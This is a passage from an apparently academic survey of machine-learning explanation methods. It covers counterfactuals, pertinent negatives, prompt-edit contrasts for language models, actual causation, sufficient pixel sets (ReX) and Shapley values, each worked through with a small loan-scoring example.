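A diverse set of counterfactuals can still be useless to the person who receives it. In the income data, the model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman who had finished high school earned no more than $50,000, and one of the counterfactuals was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. To avoid such answers, DiCE lets users specify which features may change, within what range, and how much each change should count. If the loan applicant rules out a longer credit history, the remaining minimal changes are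 {u} and {d, q}.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write what they know as linear constraints and can return a range of answers instead of a single point. In the paper's example, a decision tree classifies water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10, the answer is any amount of warming between 10 and 110 degrees. The tool works on decision trees, so for other models it needs a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. Answers found this way are valid for the surrogate tree, but the explainer still has to run the original model to check them.

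### What must be present and what must be absent

Doctors often diagnose partly by what a patient doesn't have. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The paper defines a pertinent positive as the smallest set of present features that is enough for the classification, and a pertinent negative as the smallest set of features that must stay absent.

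Their method finds pertinent negatives by looking for a small addition δ to the input x that changes the class. It minimises

c · max{s₀ − s₁, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

s₀ is the model's score for the original class after the addition, and s₁ is the highest score of any other class. The first term favours additions that raise s₁ above s₀, up to a margin of κ. The middle terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term favours realistic results. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

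For a pertinent positive, δ is part of the input itself, and the search looks for a small part that the model still assigns to the original class when everything else is blank. For one handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5 if it had been added.

In the loan model, we can treat a 1 as present and a 0 as absent. The refused applicant has two pertinent positives. Each combines a short history and high card use with either the late payment (score 7) or the inquiries (score 6.5). There is no pertinent negative, because all four marks are already present. The applicant described earlier, who had every mark except high card use, was approved with a score of 5.5. That applicant's pertinent negative is high card use, which would have raised the score to 9.5.

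These answers depend on how the file records the facts. If the bank recorded "low card use" instead of "high card use", the same approval would rest on something present rather than absent. For images, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the background colour as absence, which is natural for white digits on black but less obvious for a photograph. A pertinent positive is guaranteed to give the output only when the rest of the input is blank. It may not be a sufficient set (see the next section), which keeps the output the same whatever the other features are.

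*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a related approach for language models. It removes parts of the worked examples in a prompt to find which parts the output depends on. This removed ordinary prose and left mostly the logical structure of the examples, such as declarations and logical expressions.

### Contrasting free text

A language model that writes an answer has no class label to change. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replace the label with a scoring function g, which rates how a new response differs from the old one in some respect the user cares about. If x₀ is the original prompt and y₀ the response to it, the task is to find a prompt x, with response y, that

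minimises the number of edits from x₀ to x, subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ t

where t is a threshold. One of their scoring functions uses a second model to estimate how likely y is to contradict y₀. Another uses a model trained to predict which of two responses people would find more helpful. A third, for summaries, gives high scores when the prompts share most of their wording but the responses do not.

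The program edits a prompt by hiding a piece of it, one to three words long, and having another language model fill the gap. The simpler of the two algorithms, m-CELL, tries every piece, keeps the edit with the highest score, and repeats this on the remaining pieces. For a document of 200 pieces, this could take 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs of the model. The main algorithm, CELL, is limited to a fixed number of runs. It uses some to try new edits of the original prompt and others to build on promising edits, and gradually narrows the search to the best few.

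In one example, a prompt about right-wing conservatism produced the reply that political trends are complex. Removing "right-wing" from the prompt produced a reply that contradicted the first.

Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on 500 prompts about moral questions, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. CELL found a less helpful response for 88% to 95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. The simpler search found them for 85% to 90% and 54% to 66% of prompts, respectively, usually with slightly smaller edits. On long documents, the number of runs CELL needed levelled off, while the simpler search became so slow that they stopped it after two minutes.

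Another experiment compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the reply would contradict the original. CELL's prompts produced contradictory replies in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the language model's rewrites. CELL could try many edits and score each one for contradiction, whereas the rewriting model had one attempt and no feedback, so the result shows that searching is better than guessing once. This fits the finding in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), discussed in a later section, that models often fail when asked to write counterfactuals for their own decisions.

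A high score doesn't guarantee an informative contrast. *ICX360* (2025), which describes a toolkit for explaining language models, gives an example in which a model was asked "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?" and answered "Airline". After ten runs, the explainer changed "way" to "price", and the model answered "$1,099". Because the edit turned the prompt into a different question, the reader learns little about why the model preferred flying.

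Language models also often give different responses to the same prompt, so a changed response may have nothing to do with the edit. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) deals with this by running each prompt many times and scoring the responses together. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A classifier rated the stories negative on average, though not every one. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, but the model still wrote many negative stories. The word therefore explains the negative average, but removing it might not have been enough if the goal had been to get almost no very negative stories.

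Repeated sampling helps only if there are enough samples. In a study of political leaning, Goethals and colleagues gave two models news headlines and used a classifier to label the articles the models wrote. A word counted as an explanation if hiding it brought the share of right-leaning articles below five in ten. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time. Even if hiding a word has no effect, ten runs will give fewer than five right-leaning articles about one time in six, so a fifteen-word headline would yield two or three explanations by chance. Some of their headlines scored 80%, where such chance results are rare, but the single-word explanations for headlines closer to 50% need more runs to be reliable.

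### Too many equally small changes

There are usually several minimal changes that would give another output. For example, suppose a model counts up to twenty marks against an applicant and approves anyone with ten or fewer. An applicant with all twenty would be approved after removing any ten, so there are 184,756 minimal changes of the same size, too many to list in a letter.

Whoever writes the letter has to choose which counterfactual to give, and could choose whichever suits the bank, a danger that a later section discusses. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts the person can change. This seems right for someone who wants a loan, but the selection still isn't neutral. Stating how the selection weighted different changes would at least let the applicant object to the weights.

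For small models, the complete list of minimal changes is worth having because it can be used to find the sets of marks that are sufficient for the output. For example, taking one mark from each of {h}, {u} and {d, q} gives {h, u, d} or {h, u, q}, which are exactly the combinations that are enough for a refusal. Geibinger and colleagues describe this general relation between minimal changes and sufficient sets.

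### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make the model get it wrong. Attackers find such inputs by solving the same kind of optimisation problem used to find counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues describe the result as "a counterfactual by a different name". For an image classifier, the nearest input with another label may look identical to the original, and telling a person that a few thousand pixels should each have been slightly darker doesn't explain the output to them.

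Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in two ways. First, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect digit recogniser would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask how a particular 3 would have to change to be classified as a 9. Second, an adversarial example still works if there is another one closer to the original input, but a counterfactual that is not the closest may include changes that weren't needed to alter the output. If a woman whose application was rejected is told that she would have been accepted if she earned more and were a man, she may blame her sex even though the higher income alone would have been enough.

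According to Freiesleben, searches on images so often produce adversarial examples because training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be of a kind absent from the training data. The problem is usually milder in tabular data, which has fewer features and simpler relations between them, but it still occurs. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets.

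The usual remedy is to penalise unrealistic inputs, as Dhurandhar and colleagues do with the autoencoder. This helps if the explanation is for a customer, but it may remove the finding that matters most to an engineer, because the model really is sensitive to pets or to invisible changes in pixels.

### Inputs that the training data do not support

A counterfactual input can also lie in a region with no training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if one can move from it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without the model's output changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired output but there is no such training example.

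To look for such pockets, they took an input and found the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label. They then sampled many points within that distance of the input and checked which ones connected to real examples. Depending on the dataset and model, 29% to 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

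This shows that the pockets exist. Laugel and colleagues also tested how often explanation methods return unjustified counterfactuals, running three published methods on inputs where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, where pockets were most common, 94% to 98% of the results were justified. The lowest figure was 63%, for two of the methods on a small dataset about iris flowers.

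Checking for justification requires the training data, which an outside explainer may not have. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual is believable. Logistic regression, a simple model that divides the inputs with a single straight boundary, never has isolated pockets, so all its counterfactuals pass, including a 400-year-old applicant if the model would approve them. A search for believable counterfactuals must therefore also limit how far they may lie from real cases.

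### What a valid counterfactual proves

Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations are always truthful about the model, because they report its actual outputs. This is correct in a narrow sense. If the model refuses the original record and approves the same record with low card use, then that change alone is enough to change the decision. This holds even if the changed record is adversarial or far from any training data.

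A change that gives another output may not be the smallest one that does. For the loan model, we know the change is the smallest because we checked all sixteen records, but a search through a large network's inputs may have missed a smaller one. The features left unchanged may still have mattered. In the law school demonstration, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that race played no part in the predictions for white students.

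The counterfactual also does not show why the model behaves as it does. The points model and the second bank's two checks make identical decisions, so every counterfactual that is valid for one is valid for the other. A single counterfactual is of little help even in predicting the model's other decisions. An applicant who learns that low card use would have secured the loan might expect the model to refuse anyone with high card use, but it approves five of the eight records that have it.

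In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to find its cause. They test an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do with other edited prompts, which a single successful edit cannot show.

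## Finding the parts of an input that caused the output

Removing just the late payment or just the inquiries does not change the refusal, but removing both gets the applicant the loan. Neither is therefore a cause under the classic dependence theory, in which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and it fails when a second factor would have produced the effect anyway.

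In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people would still say that Suzy broke it.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, first published in 2001, deals with such cases by applying the but-for test while certain facts stay fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Take an event E and a set of variables X whose actual values are x. Then X = x is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

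- AC1: X really has the values x, and E really happens.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents E.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

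A model of the bottle needs a variable for each throw and another for each hit. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and suppose Suzy had not thrown, nothing hits the bottle, so her throw is an actual cause. If we suppose instead that Billy had not thrown, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. Halpern knows of no way to show that any such definition is right, and defends this one by the answers it gives in examples like these.

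In the loan model, no entry in the file affects another, so any entry we leave alone keeps its actual value and W can be empty. AC2 then requires only that changing X produces an approval, and AC3 rules out unnecessary changes. The actual causes among the inputs are therefore the minimal changes found in the previous section: {h}, {u} and {d, q}.

Halpern calls each member of such a set part of a cause, and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. The late payment, for example, is only part of a cause here. It would be a cause by itself under the older versions of the definition, because under them we can also suppose that the applicant had made few inquiries.

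### Degree of responsibility

In 2004, the computer scientist Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a way to grade causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the sets X and W, which are chosen to make the total as small as possible. A feature that belongs to several causes gets the highest degree among them. The short history and the high card use therefore each have responsibility 1, and the late payment and the inquiries each have 1/2.

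These numbers reflect how many things would have to change together, not the size of each contribution, so the late payment and the inquiries get the same degree even though one adds 3 points and the other 2.5. They are also not shares of the refusal, since here they add up to 3 rather than 1.

Responsibility falls when there are more reasons for the same output. If the applicant had made few inquiries, the score would have been 7 and removing the late payment would have been enough for approval, so the late payment's responsibility would have been 1. When an applicant has twenty marks in the earlier model that allows up to ten, each mark has a responsibility of 1/10.

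### Sufficient sets

A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. In the loan model, the minimal sufficient sets for the refusal are {h, u, d} and {h, u, q}, the two combinations found in the previous section.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, treat a minimal sufficient set as an answer to "why this output?" and a minimal change as an answer to "why not another?". They prove that the sets of either kind are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every set of the other kind. For example, if the sets of one kind are {h, u, d} and {h, u, q}, the sets of the other kind are {h}, {u} and {d, q}.

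A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every minimal change. Otherwise, we could make the change while holding the whole sufficient set fixed, and the output would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every minimal change is sufficient. If it were not, altering some features outside the set would change the output. Those features would include a minimal change that shares no feature with the set, which contradicts the assumption.

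A feature therefore belongs to every sufficient set exactly when changing that feature alone can change the output. Here those features are the short history and the high card use.

Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the relation holds only when the foil is "any other output". In the version of the loan model that refers applicants who score above 6 and up to 8, the minimal changes that lead to a referral are {d} and {q}, and the smallest set that overlaps with both is {d, q}. Holding the late payment and the inquiries fixed rules out a referral but doesn't guarantee a refusal, because with low card use the score is 5.5 and the model approves. When the foil is a specific output, the features found this way are therefore enough to prevent that output, but may not be enough to guarantee the original one.

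Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, prove that the relation also holds outside ordinary classifiers, for logs of events that either obey or break a rule. One of their rules requires a delivery robot to serve every request and to charge immediately after its battery runs low. If the log ends with a low battery, that entry alone is sufficient for a violation. They also prove that the minimal changes coincide with the causes under a definition adapted from Halpern's, as in the loan model.

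### What exact solvers guarantee and what they cost

A large model has too many possible combinations of values for the remaining features to test each one, so exact methods translate the model into logic or arithmetic and give it to a solver, a program that either proves that no combination changes the output or finds one that does. The simplest procedure starts with every feature fixed and releases them one at a time. If the solver finds that releasing a feature could change the output, the procedure fixes it again. The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient set.

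This works well for moderately sized models. Ignatiev and colleagues trained ensembles of small decision trees on six datasets and found every minimal sufficient set and every minimal change for each case. The average time per case ranged from 0.1 to 17 seconds across the datasets. In another experiment, a tree ensemble classified handwritten digits as real or computer-generated. The minimal changes showed that altering a single pixel near the edge could reverse the answer. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had apparently learned to rely on them.

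Neural networks are much harder for solvers, which usually prove less about them. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The guarantee covered changes of at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, where pixel values typically run from 0 to 1. The solver therefore proves that slight changes to the pixels outside the explanation cannot change the label, but not that the label would stay the same if those pixels changed more. Even with this limited guarantee, the leading earlier method, VERIX+, took between 14 and 185 seconds per image on average.

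The search is slow partly because a solver cannot test features separately and then release all the harmless ones together. In the loan model, we can release the late payment or the inquiries without affecting the refusal, but not both. FAME avoids many separate tests by calculating a cautious upper limit on the combined effect of releasing a group of pixels. On one traffic-sign network, it found sets averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VERIX+. FAME's sets are always sufficient for the permitted changes, but they may include unnecessary pixels because the limit overestimates the effect of releasing the others. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that starts with a much smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and adds detail only as needed.

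### ReX

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement instead. Its tool, ReX, looks for a small set of pixels such that the classifier still gives the original label when all the other pixels are replaced with a preset masking value. ReX only needs to run the classifier, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

Chockler and colleagues connect this definition to actual causes by starting from a completely masked image. A minimal set of pixels that restores the label is an actual cause of the masked image not getting that label, because revealing those pixels would change the result. Similarly, in the loan model, a record with no marks scores 0 and is approved, and the smallest additions that would turn the approval into a refusal are {h, u, d} and {h, u, q}. These are the sufficient sets, whereas starting from the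 applicant's real record gives the minimal changes.

Finding the exact answer is intractable for large images, so ReX approximates it in five steps:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier with each combination of rectangles visible.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the number of rectangles in the smallest combination that includes it, keeps the label and contains none that it could do without.
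3. It divides the important rectangles into four again and repeats the process. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while dividing the other. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
4. It repeats all this from different random divisions, 20 by default. Each time, it shares a rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels, and then it averages the results.
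5. It starts again from a fully masked image and reveals the pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

The paper's pseudocode for the second step differs from this definition. It counts how many other rectangles must be masked before masking this one changes the label. In the loan model, the definition gives all four marks a responsibility of 1/3, while the pseudocode gives 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, as before.

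The last step guarantees that the chosen pixels produce the label under that mask, though some of them may be unnecessary. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail, especially for adversarial images, but report that they have not seen it fail in practice.

They compared ReX with eight other tools on four image collections and three networks. They applied ReX's last step to every ranking, since the other tools only rank pixels, and measured how much of the image each ranking needed. The table shows the average percentage for ReX and four of the other tools on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

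| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the last step, against about 4 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values. The size comparison gives ReX some advantage, because the other methods were not designed to find small sufficient sets. On another measure, how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are added in ranked order, LIME did better than ReX on all four collections with the ViT network.

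A further test used photographs with black patches added without changing the label. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels ReX chose lay outside the patches. This was the best result, but KernelSHAP scored 92% while selecting about two-thirds of the image, so most of the image must have been outside the patches.

An image often has several small sufficient sets, and Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) looked for more than one in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sets included part of the racket, but a third consisted of part of the player's shorts. The network's confidence in the label was slightly higher for the shorts (0.25) than for either of the other sets (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have no reason to suspect a problem.

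### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets of pixels

A set of pixels can be enough to produce a label without reproducing the network's confidence in it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of the photograph's pixels got the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04.

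Kelly and Chockler therefore add further categories. A set of pixels is necessary if masking it in the full image changes the label. It is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and 1-complete if it also gives the same confidence as the full image. Adjustment pixels are the extra pixels that bring a complete set to the original confidence.

In the loan model, {h, u, d} is complete because these three marks alone score 7, a refusal, and without them the score is 2.5, an approval. If we treat the score as the confidence, only the full set of four marks is 1-complete, and the inquiries are the adjustment that raises the score from 7 to 9.5.

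Across three networks and three image collections, the sufficient sets that ReX found covered about 4% of the image on average, but reproducing the original confidence took about 53%. A small highlighted patch may therefore correctly explain why the network assigned the label while leaving out most of what produced its level of confidence.

Masking a complete set also shows how the network classifies the rest of the image. The network labelled one photograph "leaf beetle" once the pixels that were complete for "ladybug" were masked. It changed its label for another from colobus monkey to guenon, a different kind of monkey, when the pixels around the muzzle were masked. This suggests that the network had used the muzzle to tell the two kinds apart, which the sufficient set alone would not have shown.

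### What each kind of answer is good for

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) distinguishes sufficient explanations, counterfactual explanations and actual causes by the actions they can guide. The example is the imaginary lender described earlier, which requires income plus five times savings to exceed $225,000. In this version, savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income.

A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee an output. Savings of $45,001 guarantee approval whatever the applicant's income. An income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 are also enough, because they produce savings of $40,000 and a total of $250,000. But if the applicant then spends $20,000 of the savings, the total falls to $150,000 and the lender refuses. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to list the variables that nobody may interfere with. Such an explanation suits someone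 who has not yet applied and wants to be certain of the result.

A refused applicant usually needs a counterfactual explanation. Beckers wants the explanation to specify which variables must stay fixed and which must be allowed to change in response.

Actual causes, as Beckers defines them, are useful when no single change would have altered the output. For example, suppose an applicant has an income of $250,000 and savings of $125,000, and either is enough alone for approval. Neither then gives a counterfactual explanation. But an income of $200,000 would not have been enough without the savings, so the income of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. This would matter to an applicant considering both taking a job that pays $200,000 and spending the savings.

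Something can be part of a sufficient explanation without being a cause. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is enough to ensure that the building doesn't burn down, but it isn't a cause of the building's survival. Beckers's definition excludes the fire because its absence would have ensured the same result without relying on the sprinklers.

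In the small loan model, each of the four marks is an actual cause of the refusal by Beckers's definition. The same is true by Halpern's definition, except that the late payment and the inquiries are a cause only as a pair.

### Varying features independently

This close agreement depends on the inputs not affecting one another. Beckers proves that under this condition several notions of sufficiency are equivalent to one another, and so are several notions of counterfactual dependence. Beckers also says that the condition rarely holds in the real world.

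Suppose an applicant in the loan model has a short history, high card use and a late payment, but few inquiries. The score is 7 and the model refuses. Suppose also that the applicant could have paid on time only by borrowing elsewhere, which would have led to many inquiries. The score would then have been 6.5 and the model would still have refused, so avoiding the late payment would not have helped. But if we hold the inquiries at "few", as AC2 allows, removing the late payment lowers the score to 4. The late payment is therefore an actual cause, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is. An adviser who told the applicant this without mentioning that the inquiries were held at "few" would mislead them.

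Chockler and colleagues argue that the independence assumption is accurate for images, not merely convenient, because the visible parts of a bus do not change when somebody stands in front of it. This seems right for a question about how a classifier responds to edited images. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, are more cautious and think that some real images may contain causal connections between pixels. They describe a pair of pixels in which switching on the first turns off the second, the same structure as in the example of the two rocks. No current method takes such connections into account.

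### What a masked pixel means

In the loan file, a 0 means that the applicant does not have the mark, but a masked pixel still has a colour, and the classifier responds to it as it would to any other colour. A set of pixels that is sufficient against a black background may therefore not be sufficient against a grey one or another photograph. Kelly and Chockler let the user choose the mask, which can be another image, but their own experiments set every masked value to 0.

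A set of pixels that is sufficient under one mask may also stop being sufficient as more of the original image appears. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug", the same label it gave the full photograph. Revealing at most 20 more of the photograph's pixels changed the label to one for a young newt. This cannot happen in the loan model, where adding a mark never lowers the score. Pixels are sufficient in the stricter sense used earlier only if the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take, and ReX doesn't test that.

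Masking works especially badly when the output reports that something is missing. If a classifier labels a completely masked brain scan "no tumour", no pixels are needed for that label, so the definition behind ReX gives an empty explanation. Chockler and Halpern propose judging an explanation over a range of images instead. The chosen pixels should lead to "no tumour" with high probability whatever the rest of the scan contains, and changing some of them, perhaps along with other pixels, should be able to produce "tumour".

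But tumours are rare, so a single healthy pixel could pass this test because almost every scan gets the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern therefore recommend calculating the probabilities over patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and requiring near certainty. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all likely sites. Tools that rank pixels cannot easily find such a set, because a tumour could appear anywhere and no pixel stands out. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a simpler explanation is a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for any tumour to fit between them.

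## Measuring how much a feature or concept changes the output

Feature attribution methods give each feature a number meant to measure the size of its contribution, which actual causes, sufficient sets and degrees of responsibility don't measure. The obvious number for the late payment is the 3 points it adds to the refused applicant's score. A short history and high card use add 4 points together but nothing alone, so how to divide those points between them is less obvious.

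### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as players. We start from a reference input, switch the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and note how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. For feature i out of n features, this is

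φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the reference applicant has none of the four marks, and we add them one at a time. The late payment always adds 3 points and the inquiries always add 2.5, so those are their Shapley values. The short history adds nothing if it comes before the high card use and 4 points if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the 24 possible orders, so the short history has a Shapley value of 2. The high card use also has a value of 2, by the same reasoning. The four values add up to the score of 9.5.

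*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) lists four conditions and says that only this formula satisfies all four. The players' values add up to the whole payoff. A player who never changes v gets zero. Two players who always change v by the same amount get equal values. If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

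These conditions don't determine which output to divide. An applicant might care more about the decision than the score. We can write the decision as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The late payment changes the decision only when the short history and high card use are already present and the inquiries are not. This happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so its value is 1/12. The inquiries also get 1/12, and the short history and high card use get 5/12 each. The late payment therefore contributes the most to the score but ties with the inquiries for the smallest contribution to the decision.

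### The reference input as a hidden foil

Every Shapley value compares the applicant with a reference, and a different reference can give very different values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" Common choices include an input of all zeros, the average input, a sample of training data and, for images, a blurred copy. The reference works like a foil, but people who receive the values often don't know what it was.

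| Output divided | Reference | Short history | High card use | Late payment | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | No marks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Decision | No marks | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Score | Every mark except high card use | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Score | A population in which half have each mark, independently | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5.75 |

The third row uses the approved applicant from earlier sections, who scored 5.5. Only card use differs between the two applicants, so it receives the entire attribution. Card use ranks above the inquiries in the last row but below them in the first.

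*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) connects the reference to a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. The reference determines what counts as normal, so an applicant with no marks may be a poor choice if most applicants have one or two.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of Shapley values that makes the foil explicit. The reference is an input that reaches a chosen target outcome, found by searching for a minimal change. For the refused applicant, this could produce the third row of the table. But the search could equally return the record with a long credit history, and then the short history would get all 4 points and card use would get none.

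The choice of reference can also hide a feature that an approval depended on. The approved applicant in the third row would have scored 9.5 with high card use. But when the reference is a record with no marks, this applicant's card use is assigned zero, because card use is low in both records.

### Features that vary together

When the reference is a population, we must choose how to fill in the features not yet switched to the applicant's values. The interventional (or marginal) version draws them from the whole population. The conditional (or observational) version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features already switched.

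Suppose a model outputs twice the value of feature 1 and does not use feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1 in the data. Both features equal 1 for the person in question and average 0 in the population.

| Features known | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only in the third row, where only feature 2 is known. The interventional version uses the population average for feature 1 and gets 0. The conditional version uses 1, the value feature 1 must have when feature 2 is 1, and gets 2. Averaged over the two orders, the interventional Shapley values are 2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, while the conditional values are 1 and 1. A weaker correlation shifts less credit to feature 2. With a correlation of 0.5 and features of equal spread, Rozenfeld's formula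 for linear models gives conditional values of 1.5 and 0.5.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues hold that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. They also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the features the model did use, and this left less credit for those features.

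The case for the interventional version is that someone who wants to change the model's output needs to know which inputs the model uses. Rozenfeld adds that these inputs are only numbers in a file, so changing one does not change the others, even if the real quantities are causally linked. The conditional version treats the inputs as if they were causally linked in both directions. In the example, features 1 and 2 would get values of 2 and 0 if feature 1 caused feature 2 and received credit first, and 0 and 2 if the causation ran the other way. The conditional values, 1 and 1, are the averages of these. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and should not be used with correlated features.

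This objection is good against reading the second 1 as an effect on the model, but weaker if the goal is to learn what feature 2 reveals about the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could show that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through other features, even though its developers excluded the attribute. They concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the attribute.

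Another argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. A complicated model may behave erratically on such inputs because its training data contained nothing like them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats this as a real drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. Rozenfeld regards it as a practical problem that researchers can partly fix.

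Conditional values require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is usually unknown, so software has to estimate it. In the human study in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, conditional values made analysts more confident but no more accurate.

People who use Shapley values may not know which version they have. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version.

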